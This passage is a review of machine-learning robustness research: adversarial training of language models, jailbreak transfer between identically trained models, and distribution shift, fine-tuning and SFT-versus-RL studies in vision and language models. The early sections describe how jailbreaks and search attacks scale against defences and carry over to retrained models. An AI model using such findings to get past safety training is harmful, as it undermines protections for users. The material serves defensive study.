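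A real attacker may use a different kind of attack from the one the developer trained against. Howe and colleagues trained the models on attacks that put text at the end of a prompt. When they moved this text to a point 90% of the way through the prompt, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Size therefore helped the defence carry over to a slightly different attack but not to a very different one. The last test took a lot of compute, so the researchers ran it only once per model.

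Larger models had no advantage in two other tests of transfer. Training against a strong search protected models of all sizes about equally well against a weaker one. Training against a very weak search helped small models more than large ones against the strong search.

### Whether attack or defence gains more from computation

Even a defence that works may be too expensive if attackers can overcome it cheaply. Howe and colleagues therefore measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success, and how this amount grows as the developer spends more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship is close to a straight line, which corresponds to

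A = k × D^s

D is the computation used for adversarial training, A is the computation the attacker needs, and k and s are constants for a given model. The exponent s is the slope of the line. If s is 1, doubling D doubles A. If s is 0.5, doubling D multiplies A by only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and the developer has to quadruple D to double A.

The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attack becomes more successful if both sides double their compute. The slope was lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training. These results are less encouraging than those that Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, presented a year earlier in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024). There, the compute an attacker needed rose in proportion to the developer's, although defence already required orders of magnitude more compute than attack. The two amounts are not directly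 comparable, because adversarial training protects a model on every input, while the attacker's figure is for a single input.

Howe and colleagues still think that larger models may eventually favour the defender, because a given amount of adversarial training forces the attacker to use more compute when the model is larger. In the equation, k rises with model size. If s is 0.5 and k is four times as high for a larger model, moving to that model quadruples the compute an attacker needs, with no extra adversarial training. The smaller model would need 16 times as much adversarial training to achieve the same increase. If k keeps rising, at some size an attack will take more compute than the defence.

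That forecast extends a trend well beyond the largest model in the experiment, which had about 12 billion parameters. It also assumes that attackers won't find better methods. Gleave points out that larger models are more valuable to attack, so attackers may put more resources into attacking them. But developers could find examples for adversarial training more efficiently, or combine adversarial training with filters and longer reasoning, and these might raise the slope.

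### Identically trained models with different weaknesses

Most studies of size compare one model of each size, which is risky if two models with the same size and training can have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much these weaknesses can differ in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

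Chang and colleagues started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, which came from 25 mixtures of pretraining data. The three pretraining runs for each mixture differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. The researchers then made two models from each base model, 150 in all, using the same safety training examples in a different order for each. They call these pairs twins. Because twins come from the same pretraining run, they share whatever happened by chance during it.

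Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated how closely their non-refusal rates matched from prompt to prompt, correcting for randomness in the responses.

| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run (twins) | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the same data nor the same run | 0.779 |

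Twins failed on almost the same prompts. Repeating pretraining with the same data changed which prompts worked, and changing the data as well made little further difference. The pattern held for all 25 mixtures and, in smaller tests, for models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. Even repeating a run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, apparently because tiny variations in how processors calculate add up over a long run.

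The average failure rate was more predictable from the data. The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variation between models in how often jailbreaks worked, although the uncertainty is large (12% to 70%). The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of post-training examples for 19%. The training recipe therefore has a good deal of influence on how often a model fails, but much less on which prompts it fails on.

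These differences matter when developers test a single model. Out of 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective one was the same for a model and its twin in 67% of cases, but for models from separate runs on the same data in only 27%. A developer who retrains a model from scratch therefore cannot assume that the old list of weaknesses still applies. Retraining also offers little protection, because the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model worked only about 7% less often against a model from a different run. An attacker could reuse most of them.

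Chance differences between runs also make it harder to compare sizes. When Chang and colleagues picked one model from each of two data mixtures, the model from the mixture with the higher average failure rate had the lower failure rate in 23% of cases. The Pythia results also come from one pretraining run per size, so the unexpected result on spam could be partly due to chance. The fall from nearly 100% to under 20% on film reviews is probably too large and steady to be luck.

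### The limits of scale in image classification

Researchers have studied adversarial training in image classification for longer, and they reached a discouraging conclusion about scale before the work on language models. The usual test is CIFAR-10, with an automated search that may change each pixel only slightly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on it, varying their size, the training method, the strength of the attacks in training and the use of synthetic images. For the best models at each level of computation, they found

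accuracy under attack ∝ computation^0.01

Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, so a model with 60% accuracy under attack would reach about 61.4%. Adding a million synthetic images helped much more, and model size mattered more once those images were available. The exponent may be somewhat too low, because Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce one published result. They got 59.9% with a setup for which its developers had reported 63.6%.

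Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of model size and data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack to

L = a / N^α + b / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and it is lower when the images are better. Enlarging the model reduces only the first term, so it helps very little when there is too little data.

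Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record-holder, a model with 267 million parameters, by about one point with a 79-million-parameter model that used the same amount of training computation but saw more images. With more computation, they raised the record by about three points to 73.7%. Their equations predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

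Part of this ceiling comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had misclassified. They often could not recognise the original object either, and some images now clearly showed something else. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit for models. After the researchers removed 727 images they judged invalid, the model's accuracy was 79.5%, still 17 percentage points below the estimate of 96.5% for people. Three team members are a very small sample, but the result shows that 100% accuracy is not a sensible target on this test.

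Howe and colleagues later studied the same question for language models and also considered the resources an attacker needs. In vision, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more favourable trend, in which each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. The rate was close to 50% for a small standard network and below 15% for one of the largest. But the success rate is averaged over random changes, shapes or objects covering part of the image, blur and similar damage, and artistic versions of familiar objects. Few of these involve searching for the particular model's weaknesses. The trend is good evidence that larger vision models handle altered images better on average, and it does not contradict the much slower progress against deliberate attacks.

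## Is it diversity, quantity or resemblance to the test?

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training images but did not identify which property of those images was responsible. If their number or their resemblance to the test images matters more than their variety, CLIP's success is weaker evidence that a broadly trained model can handle inputs unlike its training data.

### Pretraining for camera traps

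In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) changed these properties one at a time. They pretrained image networks on altered versions of two datasets, then fine-tuned each network to name the animal in photographs from camera traps (automatic cameras in the wild). The fine-tuning set had 129,809 photographs and 182 species. One test used photographs the same cameras took on other days, and the other used photographs from cameras missing from the training data. The score, macro F1, gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

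The task suits this kind of experiment because networks pretrained on ImageNet lie on a clearly higher line than networks trained from scratch. Ramanujan and colleagues could therefore see how much of this advantage remained after each change to the pretraining data.

The number of pretraining images mattered most. Researchers pretrained networks on subsets of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs, and iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi. The subsets ranged from 150,000 images down to 5,000, and robustness fell as they shrank. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, still made networks much more robust than training from scratch. With 5,000 images, or five per class, pretraining no longer improved robustness.

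Variety had surprisingly little effect on robustness. Using four times as many classes, with a quarter as many images in each, made no difference whether the total was 60,000 images or 300,000. The variety within each class didn't matter either. The researchers sorted part of ImageNet into 16 broad classes, such as birds and furniture, and filled each class from 4, 8 or 12 narrower categories while keeping the total number of images constant. All three versions gave similar results.

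Resemblance to the test also mattered less than one might expect. Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's roughly 600 object classes were as robust to new cameras as those pretrained only on its roughly 400 animal classes, although the animal pictures gave slightly higher scores overall. Stray animals in the object pictures probably don't explain the equal robustness, since only 1.1% of the images in a carefully labelled sample of ImageNet contained both objects and animals.

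The pictures did have to look roughly like photographs to work well. Pretraining on fractals, which are abstract computer-generated patterns, helped much less than pretraining on the same number of real images, though it was better than no pretraining. A set of 150,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion, a program that draws realistic images from text, worked as well as real photographs. At 1.2 million, the generated pictures worked slightly less well than real ones, perhaps because they were less cluttered.

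Other differences between the networks complicate the result on quantity. Every pretraining run made 90 passes through its data, so networks with fewer images also trained for fewer steps, and a small random sample contains less variety than a large one. The benefit of more data also seems to run out, because CLIP models pretrained on up to 400 million images fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) also conclude that size alone is not enough.

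Generalising from one shift is also risky. Ramanujan and colleagues repeated part of the work on DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles. For most pairs of styles, pretraining on ImageNet made no clear difference to effective robustness. It did help networks fine-tuned on infographics and tested on sketches, but that advantage depended on fine-grained labels. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones removed roughly all of it, whereas the same change had reduced robustness very little on the camera traps.

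### Why the two sets of results can both be right

Fang and colleagues found that quantity explained little of CLIP's advantage, which seems to contradict Ramanujan and colleagues' result, but the two teams measured different things. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned every network on the same camera-trap photographs before testing it, and fine-tuning can erase differences from pretraining. Fang and colleagues mostly compared models trained on whole sources, such as Flickr and ImageNet, and tested them on several shifts.

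The range of diversity also differed. Most of the altered datasets in the camera-trap study were subsets of two already broad collections. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain level of diversity, adding more helps little. That would fit the task-diversity threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in regression.

One of Ramanujan and colleagues' own experiments supports this reconciliation. They trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million images from LAION, a very large public collection of captioned web images, and tested them on ImageNetV2 and on sketches without fine-tuning. Using ten times as many images did not noticeably change effective robustness. So quantity mattered when they pretrained on small sets and fine-tuned on camera traps, but not when they trained CLIP on web data and tested it directly.

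### Mixing web sources

If variety itself makes models robust, training on a mixture of two sources should make a model at least as robust as training on either one alone. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this with six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned pictures each. Four came from Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and the other two, LAION and Conceptual Captions, came from across the web. The researchers trained CLIP models on each collection and tested them on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it.

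No source was best on every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit pictures were the most robust on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds. On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave nearly the same line.

Mixing the sources did not combine these strengths. Models trained on 7.5 million pictures from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million from either source alone. Using all 30 million pictures gave almost the same line as the smaller mixture, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, also gave the mixture's line. For robustness, training one model on both sources therefore seems to add little beyond combining two models trained separately.

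Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two classes and a linear classifier. With enough data and dimensions, they prove that

probit(acc_shifted) ≈ s × probit(acc_original)

s = [cos(θ_shifted, θ_train) × ρ_shifted] / [cos(θ_original, θ_train) × ρ_original]

Each θ is the direction that separates the two classes in one dataset, and ρ measures how cleanly the classes separate in a test. The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, so it measures how closely the training data resemble a test. The number of training images does not appear in s.

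Suppose the two tests are equally clean and their directions are 60° apart. A source that points the same way as the original test has a slope s of cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.5. A source halfway between the tests has a slope of 1. An equal mixture of the two sources points 15° from the original test, so its slope is cos 45° / cos 15°, or about 0.73. If accuracy on the original test is 84%, accuracy after the shift would be 69% with the first source, 84% with the second and 77% with the mixture.

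In this theory, a source is better the more it resembles the shifted test relative to the original test. The theory assumes a linear classifier, which real networks are not, but it reproduces what Nguyen and colleagues saw in CLIP.

Mixing sources dilutes effective robustness, but a model trained on a bigger mixture can still make fewer mistakes under shift if its accuracy improves overall. A mixture also makes sense when a developer doesn't know which shift to expect, because it should avoid the worst result on each. That benefit is more modest than the diversity view implies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and using more of the better ones, since sampling at random from everything available did not produce a better dataset.

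### Removing drawings from LAION

CLIP's most impressive results were on sketches, paintings and cartoons, which ImageNet classifiers handle badly. But its training data came from the web, where such pictures are common. Researchers had already removed near-duplicates of the test images from LAION and found that CLIP trained on the rest remained robust. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were renditions, its term for pictures with simplified or flat textures, such as drawings.

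They therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They made the classifiers strict enough that about 98% of the images placed in each category would belong there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained many images of the wrong kind.

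The next step was to train CLIP models from scratch on datasets of the same size, about 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained only on natural images were slightly more accurate on natural images than models trained on a random sample of the same size, but on most rendition tests they had about 0.4 times the accuracy. This ratio was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs did not close the gap.

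This suggests that CLIP did well on drawings mainly because it had trained on drawings, not because it extrapolated to a new domain. But coverage of the test domain does not explain everything. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so something they had learned from photographs carried over. And on shifts between kinds of photograph, such as new backgrounds, the model trained only on natural images was as robust as one trained on unfiltered LAION.

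### Functions outside the pretraining mixture

It is hard to be sure that 57 million web images contain no trace of a test. Artificial data avoid this problem. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters to infer mathematical functions from examples in the prompt, as in the regression experiments.

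One model was pretrained on a mixture of two families of linear function, one in which all 20 inputs affected the output and one in which only two did. The model identified the family from the prompt, and its predictions were almost as good as those of models trained on only one family. Pretraining on a mixture therefore barely reduced accuracy, at least when the test function came from a family in the mixture.

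Another model was trained on straight lines and sine waves, and it predicted each kind well. Yadlowsky and colleagues then tested it on sums of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one component dominated, because the sum was close to the functions it was trained on, but they became erratic when both contributed substantially and did not even follow the examples in the prompt.

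The model also predicted very fast and very slow waves poorly. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Predictions were still good for fairly rare frequencies, but broke down for those that almost never appeared in training.

Raventós and colleagues' transformers did solve new tasks, but those tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. The results are therefore compatible, and both fit the idea that a model generalises within the region its training covers. However, two function families are a very small mixture, and a model trained on hundreds might learn that functions can be added. Yadlowsky and colleagues are also cautious about language models because nobody has a clear definition of a task family, or of a blend of two, in ordinary text. They tried to repeat the experiment with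 tokens instead of plain numbers, but the model did not train properly.

### Unfamiliar inputs and biased data

Pretraining also helps with some failures and not others, which may explain why studies of different shifts disagree. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes poor extrapolation from dataset bias. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to tell cats from dogs using only daytime photographs, and users send it photographs taken at night. The model may fail because it has to extrapolate to lighting that was absent from the fine-tuning data.

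Now suppose 90% of the cats are photographed indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. A model that used only the setting would be right 90% of the time. If the pattern reversed in use, the model would be right 10% of the time. The problem here is bias in the fine-tuning data, since the data already includes both animals in both settings.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove for logistic regression that pretraining can help with the night but not with the setting. Take a model with two features:

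score = w₁ × shape + w₂ × darkness

Suppose a model scores each photograph as w₁ × shape + w₂ × darkness and calls the animal a dog if the score is positive. Shape is positive for most dogs and negative for most cats, and darkness is 0 by day and 1 at night. Every fine-tuning photograph has a darkness of 0, so fine-tuning determines w₁ but doesn't change w₂. If w₁ ends up at 2 and w₂ started at 3 by chance, a cat with a shape of −1 scores −2 + 3 = 1 at night, and the model calls it a dog. If pretraining had already set w₂ to 0, the same cat would score −2, and the model would classify it correctly.

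The setting, by contrast, varies in the fine-tuning photographs, so the data would determine its weight, and training would reach the same value from any starting point. Pretraining can fill gaps in the fine-tuning data, but in this simple case it cannot change a weight that the data determine.

Large networks behave roughly the same way. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted half of ImageNet's training images with a colour specific to each class, so that the tint helped predict the class, pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to tests where the tint was random. When they tinted or flipped only the test images, pretraining helped substantially.

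They found a similar difference in natural shifts when they separated test images that could pass for ImageNet photographs from those that could not. On sketches and other renditions, pretraining helped much more with the images that could not pass, although the sketch comparison included only 162 images that could. On ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, none of 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models had an effective robustness above 1.8 points. The largest model had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images.

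The original CLIP, which was not fine-tuned on ImageNet, did better on ImageNetV2, as we would expect from the distinction. The camera-trap results also fit the distinction if images from a new camera differ mainly in showing unfamiliar scenery.

The boundary between the two failures is not sharp. When 90% of the training images had the misleading tint, pretraining helped a little, perhaps because the exceptions were so rare that the model had to extrapolate from them. Pretraining can also leave a model with unwanted behavior on inputs missing from the fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a model that remained sensitive to tennis balls, an ImageNet class, after fine-tuning on a dataset without that class.

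### A fine-tuning set of 64 pictures

If pretraining enables a model to extrapolate, the fine-tuning data doesn't have to be large or varied, only unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the celebrity photographs, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They took 32 pictures of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, so that nothing else in the picture, such as age or hairstyle, predicted hair colour.

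A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 edited pictures was accurate and had high effective robustness, measured here by its accuracy on the worst group. The same model fine-tuned on the full celebrity dataset was barely more robust than networks trained from scratch. The small set contained no men, so the model had to extrapolate to them, which it did better than networks without pretraining. Those networks also became robust when trained on edited pictures, but they needed many more to reach a similar accuracy. A simpler set of 64 pictures of women, half of them blond, also worked, though not as well as the edited pairs.

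Developers can also combine pretraining with a separate correction for bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared pretraining with a method that retrains a network's last layer on data balanced by region, testing both on satellite images from later years than the training data. The two methods corrected largely different mistakes, and combining them corrected most of the mistakes that either corrected alone.

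These results limit the diversity view without refuting it. Broad pretraining made a tiny, narrow dataset sufficient, but a broader or larger pretraining set would not have fixed the bias in the full celebrity dataset. A developer who sees a model fail should therefore find out which kind of failure it is before paying for more data.

### Variety without coverage

Taking the drawings out of LAION reduced both the variety of the training data and their coverage of the test. To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep the test style out of training and vary the other styles. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues did this with DomainNet in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained CLIP models on datasets of similar size that combined natural photographs with different selections of other styles, then tested each model on the same sketches.

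| Training data in addition to natural photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of different objects from the test's answer list | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects not on the list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, although the model saw no DomainNet sketches in training. Diversity is therefore distinct from coverage. But direct coverage of the tested objects raised accuracy by another 14.2 points, so diversity accounted for less than half of the total gain.

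Partial coverage could even be slightly harmful. Kempf and colleagues think a model that sees sketches of only some objects on the answer list may learn that every sketch shows one of those objects. Sketches of objects not on the list could not create this shortcut, and they helped.

Resemblance still accounts for some of the 10.6 points, because paintings and clip art have something in common with sketches. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one at a time, some helped a lot, and others made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. The clearest failure was on Quickdraw, a set of crude doodles. A model trained on doodles of some objects recognised new doodles of those objects 50.7% of the time, but doodles of other objects only 1.7% of the time, even though it had seen those other objects in every other style. Inside the network, doodles shared fewer neurons and connections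 with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. The model seems to have learned to process doodles separately, so what it had learned from photographs and paintings of the same objects barely helped.

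## Does fine-tuning keep or erode the robustness of the pretrained model?

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before they use it, so the robustness it gained from broad pretraining helps only if fine-tuning preserves it. In image classification, ordinary fine-tuning removes much of this robustness, but changes to the procedure that add little compute can prevent the loss. In language models, the effect depends on the training data, the method and sometimes the size of the model. This research measures accuracy and skill, not whether a model keeps to the behaviour its developers want.

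### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2022) tested image networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Others were pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. In both cases, effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. Networks trained from scratch never had significant effective robustness.

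The networks' accuracy kept rising on both the original and the shifted tests, but it rose less on the shifted tests than the baseline predicts. By the end, the JFT networks did no better on ImageNetV2 than ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy. They kept some effective robustness on ObjectNet and on renditions such as paintings, much as Ramanujan and colleagues' pretrained networks remained more robust on camera-trap images after fine-tuning.

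Robustness peaked higher in larger networks and in those pretrained on larger and more varied data. At its peak, the best network correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet pictures that every ordinary model had got wrong, or about 10% of them. Scale and diversity therefore gave the networks robustness that ordinary training did not, but on ImageNetV2 it was gone by the time the networks were accurate enough to be useful.

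A model can evidently lose its robustness during fine-tuning even if it keeps most of its accuracy on its old task, although forgetting that task is an obvious possible explanation for the loss. One network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% while it learned CIFAR-10. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet pictures back into the fine-tuning data, its ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%, but it retained no more effective robustness than it had without them.

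### How fine-tuning distorts features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed a different mechanism. Most of an image network turns the picture into a list of features, and an output layer turns those features into an answer. Because a new task has different answers, developers normally attach a new output layer with random weights. Its first answers are poor, and training corrects them by changing the output layer and the features at the same time. The features change for inputs like the fine-tuning data but much less for other inputs, so the output layer ends up suited to the changed features and not to the features of those other inputs.

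A model with one feature shows how this happens:

prediction = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Here v is the output layer, and b₁ and b₂ define the feature. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0. If v starts at 0 and training proceeds in tiny steps, the model fits the data when v reaches about 0.79 and b₁ about 1.27, since their product is 1. b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0 during fine-tuning. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model predicts about 0.79 when the answer is 1.

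Stopping early would not help, because the prediction for the new input climbs from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. Training v alone would bring that prediction to exactly 1 and make every prediction correct. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks when the pretrained features are good and the shifted inputs differ from the fine-tuning data in directions along which those data never vary.

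To prevent this, they train the output layer alone first, and then the whole network. In the example, v would already be 1 when the second step began, so no error would be left to distort the feature. They compared the methods on ten shifts, including from sketches to photographs and from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe.

| Method | Average accuracy on original tests | Average accuracy on shifted tests |
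|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the output layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the output layer, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On eight of the ten shifts, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than training only the output layer. The exceptions were ImageNetV2 and a similar copy of CIFAR-10, where the new images closely resemble the old ones and the theory predicts little harm. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted tests to choose when to stop training, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for training only the output layer.

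They also measured how far the features moved. On a dataset of animals, features moved about 13% further for familiar kinds of animal than for unfamiliar ones, which is a small difference but in the predicted direction. With the remedy, the features moved less than a fifteenth as far for both.

### Averaging the weights

A random output layer cannot explain every loss of robustness, because robustness can also fall when the output layer is built from CLIP's class prompts. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet from that starting point. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on five shifted tests fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

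Their remedy was to average the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_pretrained + α × θ_fine-tuned

Each θ is the full list of a model's parameters, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The averaged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted tests, higher than both the original and the fine-tuned model on each measure. It takes no more computation to run than either.

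It is surprising that averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned models works, because averaging two networks that started from different random values usually gives a network no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two models, probably because the fine-tuned model started from the pretrained one. When they fine-tuned only the output layer, the two models also made different mistakes. The pretrained model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the averaged model tended to follow whichever was more reliable on those images. It is still not known why averaging works when the whole network is fine-tuned.

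Averaging also makes robustness depend much less on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Without averaging, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies under shift differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who tests only on ImageNet can't tell which rate gives the more robust model.

The method helped even where the pretrained CLIP model scored below 30%, adding 3.5 points on shifted satellite images and 6.2 on shifted wildlife photographs. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to SFT, combining early checkpoints, which give more varied answers, with later ones, which are more accurate. The combined models were more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem in at least one of several attempts, and they needed less data in later reinforcement learning.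 The damage from fine-tuning therefore depends partly on how developers do it.

### Changed rules in a card game and in navigation

The choice between SFT and reinforcement learning may affect how well a language model's new skills transfer. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to new inputs but reduced the variety of the model's outputs.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, made a more direct comparison on tasks with clear rules. They gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north", then had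 to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules.

Chu and colleagues also changed the visual input between training and testing. They trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on New York routes and tested it in other cities.

| Task and change | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
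| Cards, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Cards, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

More supervised fine-tuning made the model worse every time. Reinforcement learning made it better, but by widely varying amounts. With new card values, the model still failed 85% of the time after reinforcement learning.

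Some of the benefit also came from letting the model revise its answers after a program had checked them. In the card game with new values, reinforcement learning improved the score by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round. Reinforcement learning also needed some SFT first, because without it the model rambled too much to earn rewards. But after too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's performance under the new rules.

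### Varied instructions and worked reasoning

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, October 2025) argued that SFT's poor generalization came from the training data rather than from SFT itself. The instructions in Chu and colleagues' training data never changed, so the model could ignore them. Lin and colleagues tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They told a trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to name its moves with numbers, but scored it as if the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right" were still correct. The model succeeded 93% of the time, so it knew how to solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instructions.

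They then varied the instructions by giving the four moves random names in each training example. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the answers. For the Qwen model, the success rates were:

| Training | Sokoban, moves named by letters | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT with varied instructions | 92% | 9% | 7% |
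| SFT with worked reasoning | 73% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT with both | 97% | 40% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 76% | 10% | 80% |

Varied instructions fixed the problem of renamed moves, much as moving the coin in CoinRun taught agents to pursue it. But they barely helped on Chu and colleagues' card test, where the new values also require unfamiliar arithmetic. Nearly all the improvement on that test came from worked reasoning. SFT with both changes matched or beat reinforcement learning on almost every test. The main exception was a five-card game, which a Llama model won 37% of the time after reinforcement learning and 23% after the improved SFT.

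This result is only qualified evidence for SFT, because the worked reasoning came from another model that had been through reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem from that model and kept the correct ones. SFT could therefore pass on the results of reinforcement learning, but the experiment doesn't show that it would do as well without them. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in places. The Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 99% after the improved SFT.

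### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) try to explain why reinforcement learning does less damage. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated skills it already had. At the same score on the new task, the model had forgotten much less after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

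Reinforcement learning rewards answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model. SFT trains the model towards whatever answers are in the data, which may be far from it. Suppose a model is shown a picture of a 4 and can name any even digit to indicate that the number is even. It starts by answering "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% and "5" 20%. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and keeps the others in proportion, the model will say "4" 75% of the time and "2" 25%. If the SFT data label every even digit "2", the model will learn to say "2" every time. Both models are always right, but the KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 after reinforcement learning and ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 after SFT.

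Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on a task like this and found that the divergence on the new task predicted forgetting of an old one very well (R² = 0.96). The best predictor used the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one. The fit was weaker in language models (R² = 0.71). Standard RLHF includes an explicit KL penalty, but their reinforcement learning did not, so its tendency to stay close to the starting model came from the method itself.

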